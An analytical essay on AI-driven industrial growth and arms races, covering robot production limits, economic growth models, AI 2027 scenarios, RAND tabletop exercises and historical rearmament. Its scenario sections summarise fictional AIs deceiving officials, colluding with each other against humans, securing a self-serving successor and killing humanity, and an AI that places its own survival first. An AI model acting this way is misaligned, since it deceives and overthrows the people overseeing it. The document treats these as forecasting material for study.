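Precision gearboxes, called reducers, would run out first. A reducer lowers a motor's speed and increases its force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière priced needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far from running out. Making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or anything like the precision of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could make 10 to 30 times as many if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers each.

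Drones avoid most of these limits. They have no heavy joints, and workshops can start building them before large factories are ready, though propellers and possibly chips would eventually run short. Drones are already the robots armies use in the largest numbers, and they are also the ones industry can scale up soonest. A government wouldn't need AGI or robot workers to order a hundred million of them.

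### When AI directs the work

AGI would probably change factories before it filled them with robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides this change into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, extremely small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Davidson and Hadshar wrote this research note, which they describe as rough, for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI.

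In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones while AI coaches them, reorganizes the factory and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive and that better-run firms would triple output again. Office workers who had lost their jobs could double the manual workforce. These three factors multiply to twelve, which rounds down to about ten times today's physical output.

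That is probably too high, because the factor of three comes from the gap between top firms and average ones, and AI can't close all of it. In the third part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses an estimate that management, research, computing and worker education together account for only about a third of the gap between plants. The rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. He also starts from a smaller gap, in which the best tenth of plants get at least roughly 50 percent more than the average from the same inputs. If AI closed a third of that, the factor of three would shrink to about 1.2 and the total to about five. Ten million former office workers would also need machines to work with, such as lathes, which would have to be built first.

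Still, even a much smaller gain would affect the timing of a military buildup. Because it needs only better software, a government could get more drones out of existing plants years before robots could run those plants. Denain and Rivière leave this possibility out.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first take about a year to double. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half its physical capital. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Round-the-clock operation and better management would shorten this, while construction time would lengthen it. They have limited confidence in the one-year estimate, and in an appendix they conclude that doubling would take "a few years" instead.

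They also expect growth to speed up, because manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply each time production doubles. They think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, and the first doubling takes a year, then the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. After five years and three months there would be 512 times as many robots. They think doublings could eventually take days or weeks, citing the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats. The flies do show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but making robots also requires chip plants, which flies don't need to reproduce.

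A threshold separates the first two stages, which Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) describe in *When will androids outnumber humans?*. Their population-growth equations for humanoids separate human-run manufacturing from robots' own contribution to making robots. Robot-made growth sustains itself only if each robot, over its working life, does the work of making more than one new robot. A robot that lasts eight years and does a tenth of the work of making a robot each year makes the equivalent of only 0.8 robots, so the population shrinks unless people keep building more. If it does a fifth of the work each year, it makes the equivalent of 1.6, and the population can grow without people building more. In the model, a larger robot population can also make each robot more productive, so an industry might start below the threshold and cross it later. The dates depend heavily on the chosen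 scenario, and the baseline assumes a billion humanoids in 2050 rather than predicting that number.

### An economy that builds itself

To find the speed above that threshold, Binder used US government tables of what every industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. It includes, for example, the electricity, ore and machining used in aluminum smelting, and the aluminum used in aircraft manufacturing. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

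An economy with only smelters and machine shops shows how such tables give a maximum growth rate. Suppose a smelter makes a ton of steel a year, and a machine shop can turn a ton of steel into one new smelter or one new machine shop. With 50 of each, the economy adds 50 plants in a year and grows by half. With 10 smelters and 90 machine shops, it can add only 10, because most of the shops have no steel. An economy has a mix of industries at which it grows fastest, and in this example that mix is half smelters and half machine shops.

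*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the same problem for about 400 industries at once. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output, *A* the materials each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *B* the stock of equipment it needs. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then all output goes to one of three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

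The equation has only one solution in which every industry produces something. The growth rate *g* in that solution is the fastest the economy can sustain, and dividing 0.69 by *g* gives the doubling time in years. Binder then adds complications one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
| --- | --- | --- |
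| Free labor, everything reinvested | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption, which roughly halves growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline doubling time of about a year therefore fits an economy that reinvests all its output, but not one that also tries to make its citizens much richer. Binder's August essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

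Most other expected limits on growth make only a modest difference in his calculations. Doubling the equipment needed in copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines barely changes the result. Oil is a more serious limit because the cheap reserves would run out by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. Running everything on solar power and batteries at projected 2030 costs would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. In his technical tables, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's operating hours, although he writes in his essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots would not change growth significantly.

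Binder's assumption that robots would keep using the methods of 2017 is clearly too cautious. Factories in 2017 had offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and they used expensive, long-lasting machines to save on wages. If labor were almost free, a 1947 steel mill that employed fifty workers and used less equipment might be a better model than a modern one that employs five. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months once producers can choose cheaper methods, including old ones. Construction delays matter more at that speed, since an economy that doubles every six months has quadrupled by the time a one-year project opens. For these faster estimates, Binder assumes that AGI eliminates all the time spent on permits and regulation.

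### The first doubling takes longer

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and today's economies are far from it. With that mix, machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of American output to 17 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 percent to almost 7 percent. Robot manufacturing would be only about 1.4 percent, so most of the effort would go into the industries that supply robot makers.

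*The AI Industrial Explosion* follows this change industry by industry in its second part. It uses electricity and other utilities to measure the size of the whole economy, because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to expand. In its model, machinery and metals double within months. Utilities take a little over four years to double at today's operating hours, then about two years to double again. If plants run day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, or about four with realistic construction delays. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

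Binder checked his model against Epoch's estimate, by Denain and Rivière, and they agree fairly well for the early years. His model passes 20 million robots around the fourth year, and Epoch's estimate finds 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible after three years. The agreement is reassuring because Binder worked down from national accounts, while Denain and Rivière worked up from gearboxes and factory floors. It is weaker evidence for later years, when robots build the factories in Binder's model but not in Epoch's.

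If he is right, neither government could have an overwhelming robot industry in the first year or two after AGI, though either could have a great many drones by then.

### Doubts about full automation

Many economists expect far slower growth than any of this. Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of essential tasks, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. In their model, people limit the output of the whole economy as long as they have to do the remaining tasks, the "weak links". According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026), papers of this kind suggest that output will be about 4 percent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

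The disagreement is mostly about how many tasks people will still do. Binder's twentyfold growth assumes that people still do one task in twenty. If they had to do half, the same arithmetic would allow only a doubling. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model on the past seventy years, when machines took over tasks gradually, while Binder starts from machines that can do every task. He says the slow forecasts amount to predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

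Physical work is the most likely place for weak links. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a toy model in which moving and handling objects takes ten million times as much computing power as thinking, so AI automates cognitive work in about 11 years and physical work in about 92. That eighty-year gap depends on the assumption that computing power grows by only about 22 percent a year. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation used in the largest AI training runs has been growing about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, the gap would be about 11 years, even without gains in software efficiency. If AGI arrived a decade before capable robots, governments would spend that decade in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, in which AI makes factories smarter but people still do the physical work.

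Computer chips could also limit how fast production grows. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the most advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, and that doubling their production every year with current technology might be tricky. Binder replied that chip production is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but said he hadn't investigated in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. This gap in the model matters more for armies than chips' share of output suggests, because every autonomous drone needs a chip.

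Binder found similar growth rates across the wealthy industrial countries he tested, but he found no reliable data for China. He guesses that China could grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labor and less equipment. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. In an arms race, the difference between US and Chinese growth would matter more than the average.

Grilo (2026), in a comment introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, says that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This seems right about the calculations, which rule out a few reasons to think fast growth is impossible, such as a shortage of iron. They don't show whether AI will master physical work or whether voters will let it.

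### Weapons now or factories first

Binder's growth rates can also be used to estimate how much growth a state would give up by arming early. Suppose two states start with equal, fully automated economies. One reinvests all its output and doubles its capacity every year. The other reinvests half, spends the other half on arms, and doubles its capacity every 20 months. After three years, the first state has 8 times its starting capacity and no new weapons. The second has about 3.5 times its starting capacity and arms worth about three years of its starting output.

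If both states then switch entirely to arms, the first makes 8 units a year and the second 3.5, where a unit is one year of starting output. The first gains 4.5 units a year on the second, so it closes the 3-unit gap in about eight months. The table gives the same calculation for other dates.

| Years before both switch to arms | Capacity if all is reinvested | Capacity if half goes to arms | Arms already made by the second state | Time the first state needs to catch up |
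| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 15 months |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 11 months |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8 months |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 8.4 | 4 months |

If war is far away, waiting is clearly better. The longer the first state waits, the faster it can catch up, and after that it pulls further ahead every month. Binder holds technology fixed, but if AI is improving weapons quickly, the case for waiting is stronger, because many of the drones the second state bought in its first year will be obsolete by the third.

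A government that fears an attack will read the last column as the amount of warning the first state needs. The state needs most of that warning at the beginning, when it is least likely to have good information about its rival. The eight-month figure also depends on the first state's factories switching in a day. If they take three months to convert while the second state's switch at once, the first state needs about 13 months from the order to draw level. Throughout that time, the second state has the larger force and can use it to attack the factories the first state needs to catch up.

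Governments could also spend some, but less than half, of their output on arms. If growth falls in proportion to the share of output spent on arms, a state that spends a tenth ends the three years with about 6.8 times its starting capacity. It also has weapons worth nine-tenths of its initial annual output, which would be an enormous force. It would still need seven or eight months to catch up with the state that spent half, but it could fight with the weapons it had in the meantime. Fear of attack is therefore a good reason to order some weapons early, but a much weaker reason to turn most of industry over to making them.

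This arithmetic fits the early years after AGI less well. In Binder's model of the transition, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles its utilities in 4.3 years, barely later than one that reinvests everything, because machinery and metals can expand only so fast, however much is saved. A government couldn't simply redirect the other half to weapons, because most of it is health care, housing and restaurant meals. Weapons need the same machine tools, metals and electronics as new factories, so early arms orders would use up inputs that already limit growth.

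A general result in economics, the turnpike theorem, supports the advice to expand first and arm late. It holds for almost any product a planner might want at a distant date, whether shoes or missiles. But it assumes that the planner knows the date and has no enemies.

None of these models can predict what share of output a government would spend on arms, because the modeler has to choose it. Binder expects a military race to increase saving, as each power tries to outgrow the other, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that authoritarian states may be able to save more than democracies. In that kind of race, the savings would go into building factories. But the rivalry could also make both governments afraid of what might happen in the next eight months, in which case they would spend the money on weapons.

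## Scenarios and tabletop exercises

Scenario writers decide how much their imagined governments spend on weapons and work out what would follow. Designers of tabletop exercises instead ask people to play the officials, then observe what the players choose.

### An arms race that AI encourages

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues splits into two endings in October 2027, when a fictional American company called OpenBrain has evidence that its best AI is working against it, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In the race ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. The AI then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves the older AI's goals.

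A month later, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he nods. The arms race comes after that:

1. By mid-2028, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. It convinces the American military that China is using AI to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike, and it promises weapons that can resist them within months. Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing.
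2. The generals are uneasy about taking people out of the loop, but they speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces and the arms industry anyway.
3. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive the usual rules and AI plans the economy. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and Agent-5 directs human builders through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.
4. The zones make some consumer goods and some weapons, but most of their output is more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 they are making a million robots a month.
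5. In 2029 the AI systems propose a peace deal, under which both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed successor. It is supposed to care about both countries, but it actually serves the two AI systems that designed it.
6. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the American and Chinese AI systems agree to support each other against humans before the buildup starts, so the arms race mostly serves to get people to hand over factories and armies. In Shulman's account, distrust between people is enough to start a buildup, which AI can take advantage of later. Honest AI advisers might prevent the arms race in the scenario, but not necessarily the one Shulman describes. The two accounts are not independent evidence, because this part of the scenario links to Shulman's interview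 with Patel.

Even in a story about an arms race, only a minority of the new capacity goes to weapons, which is consistent with the arithmetic of growth. The weapons also matter less to the takeover because the successor AI does most of its killing with germs. It needs the robots mainly to run an economy without people. Limiting the military buildup alone would not have saved anyone in this story, although fear of Chinese weapons helped get the zones approved.

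### A trustworthy AI and the same arms race

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain eventually builds AI that does what its developers intend. By February 2028 the President can ask it for honest advice. It gives him three options: do nothing and let China overtake the United States, race hard enough to crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. Both countries announce special economic zones, and by May the Pentagon has first claim on the new robots. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that most of these robots work in factories and on construction sites, but "many are built for war", as various kinds of drones and missiles.

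The United States orders weapons immediately here too, even though its AI had offered a deal as an alternative. This is closer to Shulman's account, but human distrust still isn't the only cause. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings and urges Beijing to race, so neither ending shows what two governments with honest advisers would do.

In the more hopeful ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues project production of a million robots a month by mid-2028, about six months earlier than in the race ending, although this count includes autonomous vehicles and specialized factory equipment. The robot army in May is much smaller than human armies, but dangerous because its technology is far more advanced. A large robot industry would therefore not give a country an enormous robot army in the industry's first few months.

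In July the two AI systems negotiate a treaty. The arms buildup slows over the summer, while robots and factories keep multiplying. The treaty can limit the arms buildup without limiting robots and factories because it works through computer chips. Both countries gradually replace theirs with chips that run only AI bound by the treaty, so nobody has to inspect factories and decide which ones make weapons.

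A Chinese official would find this ending much less hopeful than an American official would. China's AI secretly betrays its government during the negotiations, and in 2030 a bloodless, drone-assisted coup overthrows the Communist Party. A government that expected this would have a strong reason to arm and to refuse the treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which calls for a verified slowdown by both countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

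### Armies that no government ordered

Groups other than governments could build robot armies. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of almost everyone by who intends to kill: states, institutions, individuals, AI itself or nobody.

Their scenario for states comes closer than either ending of *AI 2027* to an arms race driven by human distrust alone. Robots and cheap solar power make countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from a war. They station many millions of drones along their borders. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program red lines into the drones, which attack automatically when someone crosses one. Each attack crosses another red line, and the resulting war kills almost everyone even though the drones do what their governments programmed them to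 do.

In the scenario for institutions, robotics companies own the fleets. By 2029 their robots can mine and manufacture everything they need to make more robots. Some authoritarian governments nationalize the industry, while legislatures elsewhere split along party lines and pass no laws. The companies ask for permission to defend their home countries against the authoritarian ones but get no decision. Employees who trust the government quit, and those who remain become more loyal to their employers than to their countries. The companies build more robots than their customers need.

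Then spy drones from an authoritarian country enter one company's site. The company destroys them and attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. When its own government sends police, the company responds with a cyberattack, and the government turns to military force. Other companies start fighting their governments too, and one of these companies releases a deadly pathogen, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it has.

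In this scenario, the military buildup comes from companies whose capacity can be converted to military use, without any government ordering it. International rivalry contributes mainly by frightening the companies. The world could therefore end up with robot armies even if rivalry never forced governments to mass-produce military robots.

The least believable part is that governments with ordinary armies wait so long to act. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President uses the Defense Production Act to merge the leading AI companies in 2027, before any robot fleets exist that could resist him. But Critch and Tsimerman offer their stories as possible answers to people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they don't estimate how likely each one is.

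### Doubts about speed and politics

*AI 2027* bases its speed of robot production on a comparison with cars. American plants make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month, and the scenario reaches a million a few months later. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that no country has converted assembly lines this fast, but reply that nobody has had superintelligent managers either. Almost a million of these managers would be talking to every worker and supplier by phone, tracking each part and explaining where to install it. As a precedent, they cite the head of Nvidia's claim that Elon Musk built a huge data center in about a tenth of the normal time, which they take "with a massive grain of salt".

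Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, doubts that production could ramp up as fast as it assumes. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), he gives the best historical example for his colleagues' side, the Willow Run bomber plant. Three years after the government asked Ford to build it, the plant was turning out a bomber an hour. The scenario assumes that if officials in the 1940s could do this in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander says he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics".

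The production estimates give him better grounds. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière expected from three years of aggressive expansion. Their estimate leaves out the help from AI that Kokotajlo and colleagues rely on, so it doesn't refute the scenario. But in Binder's model, which includes robot labor, it takes about four years to reach a number of robots that the factories in *AI 2027* would probably make in less than two.

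Slower factories would delay the takeover more than they would delay the arms race. Many of the new weapons in the scenario are drones, which human workers could already make in enormous numbers, but the AI would have to wait longer for an industry that could run without people.

The political assumptions seem weaker than the industrial ones. Alexander expects competition to make governments waive their rules. If full automation brought growth of 50 percent a year and half-hearted automation brought 25 percent, he thinks delaying for more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". But a country that grew at the lower rate for one year and then matched its rival's growth rate would have an economy 17 percent smaller than its rival's, or 42 percent smaller if the delay lasted three years. Three years would be a serious loss, but a country could survive a one-year delay much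 more easily, especially if it had nuclear weapons, and its government could use that year to find out whether its AI is safe.

The scenario also has China start to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 in an all-out effort to catch up. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to win a race to superintelligence. A late start wouldn't rule out a race in 2028, but in the scenario, nationalization turns China into a determined rival.

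Another possible objection is that Agent-5 persuades officials to do more than is plausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is easy to believe for weapons orders, because arms companies regularly win contracts using human lobbyists. Persuading generals to give up human control within months would be much harder, and the takeover depends more on that than on the orders.

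### What players do

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Playing the events out forced them to be more concrete about what each side would do. Steven Adler describes a later session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people played roles such as the American president and his chief of staff, and each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. His AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of humanity if it had to choose.

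AI improves at the scenario's pace in these exercises, so they can't test whether that pace is realistic. Earlier exercises also shaped the scenario, so an arms race in a later exercise would be weak evidence for the scenario.

Other groups have run exercises with different crises. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes *Intelligence Rising*, a game about an AI race between governments and companies, through the experience of the people who ran it. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. Its reports on them, which share the title *Infinite Potential*, include ones on a race with China (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), rogue AI (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), and a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

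| Exercise | Crisis | Runs | Players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *AI 2027* exercises | AI improves as fast as in the scenario | About 25 before publication | A dozen in Adler's session |
| Intelligence Rising | Governments and companies race to build advanced AI | 43 in four years | Usually four teams |
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has AGI | 6 | 10 to 16 per run |
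| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | A cyberattack through vehicles, drones and robots kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and rogue AI turns out to be responsible | 4 | 50 in total |
| Viral Uplift (RAND) | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | 10 | 119 in total |

In RAND's two exercises on the AI race and rogue AI, players act as senior American officials advising the president. Each run takes two hours and has two turns, and the crisis usually worsens in the second.

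In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up American work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. To speed up AI companies, players suggested more investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data. The main findings include no orders for weapons.

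In Robot Insurgency, how players wanted to deal with China depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves in places like the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed rogue AI, they wanted to work with China quickly. They didn't think the United States could do both at once. All four groups wanted officials to set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis. For robots, players mostly wanted ways to turn them off, including built-in switches. They also asked for ways to deter other states and attack the rogue AI, but Smith and colleagues report no request for the mass production of military robots.

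The exercise is weak evidence that officials in a crisis don't think of robot factories first, because it gave players little reason to think of them. Only a week passes between the two turns, and a new factory takes months to build. There is also no Chinese team, so players can't frighten a rival into arming or discover that it has already started. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same run.

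In Intelligence Rising, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to the developers' findings reported in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The commitment problem predicts this kind of preventive attack. But a government can launch such an attack with the forces it already has, so the finding is little evidence about whether it would order a robot army.

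Rich Girven calls RAND's sessions a "growing empirical base" for understanding how people reason about AGI. That seems fair as long as readers don't treat the results as frequencies. Suppose a third of all groups would order military robots in a crisis like Robot Insurgency. There would still be about a 20 percent chance that none of four randomly chosen groups would do so. RAND also doesn't choose its groups at random. It mostly invites people with some connection to AI or national security, and its designers decide what crisis they face.

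Players also know they are in a game. Nobody will die if they order a strike, and no voter will punish them for trusting Beijing, so they may be more aggressive or more generous than real officials. The AI is also unrealistic, because a person has to play it. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than what a superintelligence could come up with.

Scenarios and games are more useful for finding out what a chain of events depends on. The race ending of *AI 2027* depends on a president turning down a pause while his country is ahead, and on generals giving up human control on the advice of the system that would gain it. Someone who said only that rivalry leads to robot armies could easily overlook both conditions. To test whether rivalry forces immediate mass production, a game would need an American and a Chinese team, turns that each represent several months, and budgets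 that each team must divide between factories and weapons without knowing the other's choice.

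## History: when rivalry has and has not produced mass armament

Governments have had to divide money between factories and weapons without knowing what a rival was doing, and archives now hold records of several such decisions. None of these governments had machines that could build more machines without workers. But they feared their rivals and had industries that could grow quickly, so we can check whether fear alone was enough to start mass production.

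### Battleships without a war

The Anglo-German naval race before 1914 is the clearest case here of two countries arming heavily against each other in peacetime. Dirk Bönker's *The Making of a Naval Race*, published by 1914-1918-online, traces it to German navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He thought this would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and so force Britain to accept it as an equal. Germany's leaders wanted it to become a world power and were not responding to an attack.

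Britain took about ten years to respond to Germany's naval buildup. Until well after 1906, the British navy worried more about France, Russia and money than about Germany. Russia became less of a worry after Japan destroyed the Russian fleet in the war of 1904–05. In 1908, Germany raised its building rate from three large ships a year to four. During the "navy scare" of 1909, many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, while Germans feared a sudden British attack. The British government ordered a massive building program and brought in new taxes.

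Rivalry alone was therefore enough to produce large orders, but not to shift anything close to a whole economy to arms production. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 modern battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts only completed dreadnoughts, the new type of battleship, and gives Britain 20 and Germany 13. Germany had trouble raising taxes to pay for more ships, and a growing number of critics in Berlin wanted the army to have priority again.

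Bönker thinks Britain had won the naval race almost as soon as it started, and that clear-headed observers in both countries could see this, but the building continued. Talks failed, including a visit to Berlin by the British war secretary in 1912, because neither side would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage, and Tirpitz could veto any agreement the German chancellor wanted. By then shipbuilders, newspapers, political parties and popular navy leagues had reasons to want more ships. Makers of military robots could gain similar support, and orders could then continue after the strategic reason for them had gone.

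### Warnings that did not produce orders

Twice, the United States had a dangerous rival, an official case for rearming and more than enough industry to do it, but did not rearm until a war started elsewhere.

At the end of 1938, the US Army had fewer than 500 first-line combat planes, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. In spring 1939 it adopted a program to have 5,500 planes of all types by mid-1941. Germany invaded Poland that September. The history's chapter *Production Planning and Organization* reports that the United States took no further decisive steps to rearm for more than eight months after the invasion. In April 1940 the House of Representatives seemed ready to cut the War Department's budget request by 9.5 percent. Even the generals asked for little, because they had learned not to ask for more during years of small budgets.

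Then Germany attacked France. On May 16, 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, about as many as Americans had built since the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. No responsible officer in the War Department had suggested a number like that. Within weeks people in every part of American society were demanding immediate expansion, partly because Germany's victories had shown that its forces were better than most people had thought and had left Britain as the last major power fighting it in the west.

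The case for rearming was even more explicit in 1950. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and communists won in China, a group of State and Defense Department officials led by Paul Nitze wrote a report called NSC-68. It warned that Soviet forces and their allies could immediately overrun most of Western Europe and that the Soviet Union could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, and it recommended a rapid buildup. NSC-68 gave no cost estimate, but according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, *Rearmament Versus Retrenchment*, the officials informally agreed that the military budget should rise from $13 billion a year to $35 billion or even $50 billion.

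The Joint Chiefs agreed with the report. The defense secretary formally agreed too, though he had refused to hear its conclusions at a briefing in March. President Truman received it on April 7 and asked what it would cost, saying he wouldn't "buy a pig in a poke." On May 4 he told reporters that next year's defense budget would be smaller than this year's.

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25. Truman asked Congress for another $10.5 billion in July, $1.2 billion in August and, after Chinese troops entered the war, $16.8 billion in December. By January 6, 1951, the total for the fiscal year had reached $43 billion, more than three times his original request. *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze, attributes Truman's approval of NSC-68 to the war and his decision to fight in it. Minutes published by the Office of the Historian show that he approved a revised version in December.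 China's intervention mattered too. According to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*, officials spent early 1951 preparing the full budgets under the threat of global war.

Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, later doubted that a large expansion would have happened without the invasion. He may have exaggerated a little, since the administration had already asked for another $350 million in April and a Senate subcommittee wanted to raise new spending authority to nearly $15.6 billion. Budgets would probably have risen without the invasion, but by a few billion dollars instead of thirty billion.

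The invasion also changed how Americans read evidence they already had. NSC-68 had named 1954 as the year of greatest danger. In August 1950, American military intelligence concluded that the best period for a Soviet attack would begin in 1951, because the Soviet Union's advantages would shrink as the West rearmed. British intelligence officers disagreed and expected no general war before 1955. The American argument is a version of the commitment problem, because a country that starts arming late gives its rival a reason to attack before the new weapons arrive. Ordering weapons early avoids some of that danger, but only if the rival doesn't respond to the order by deciding to attack before they are delivered.

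Neither war began with an attack on the United States. An invasion of some third country might therefore be enough to start mass production of robots, even without a war between the United States and China. But five years of hostility toward the Soviet Union had not led to mass armament on their own, even after the Soviets had the atomic bomb. These cases probably make rearmament look like a more common result of rivalry than it is, because historians write more about arms races than about rivalries in which neither side ordered many weapons.

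### Missiles that did not exist

The trigger can also be a demonstration. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Americans soon feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) includes a 1968 review by Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, that compares the official estimates from the missile-gap period.

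| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
| --- | --- |
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers ready at that time |

Even the last estimate was somewhat high. The 1960 estimate was too high by a factor of roughly six to twenty, perhaps more.

The analysts knew a lot about the missile because they could monitor Soviet test flights, but they had little information about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. Sherman Kent wrote in a February 1961 briefing note that the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but the weapon was too important to leave them out. They reasoned, sensibly, that failing to find missile sites didn't prove there were none. They also assumed that a country able to build such a valuable weapon would build it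 quickly.

In 1958, Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they worked on better ones. The same reasoning favors investing in factories and research over building early weapons when technology is improving fast. American analysts thought the Soviets were racing to deploy missiles when they were waiting for better ones. British intelligence made more accurate ICBM estimates from much the same raw evidence, so American assumptions seem to have mattered at least as much as the lack of data.

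The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* adds that the supposed gap compared American missiles then on order with mistaken forecasts of Soviet ones. Governments in an industrial explosion would have even more reason to compare future forces, since existing forces would matter much less than what each side could have the next year.

In March, Kennedy (1961) used his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* to ask for 29 missile submarines instead of 19, and for enough factory capacity to double Minuteman missile production. During the political argument over the missile gap, Time's *Defense* had reported plans for a total of 500 Minutemen.

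The new estimate in September didn't reverse the buildup. An appendix by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, in the National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961) is dated September 23. A table in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* shows the planned force growing to 900 fixed and 100 mobile Minuteman missiles, plus 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara (1967), in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, gave the actual force as 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 on submarines.

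The false estimates probably made it easier to start a missile program that officials then wanted for other reasons. Kennedy's message justified the extra Minuteman capacity without relying on a missile gap. He argued that the future was uncertain and called the extra capacity insurance that the country might never use. According to Weapons and Warfare, officials also began to realize over the summer of 1961 how far ahead the United States was.

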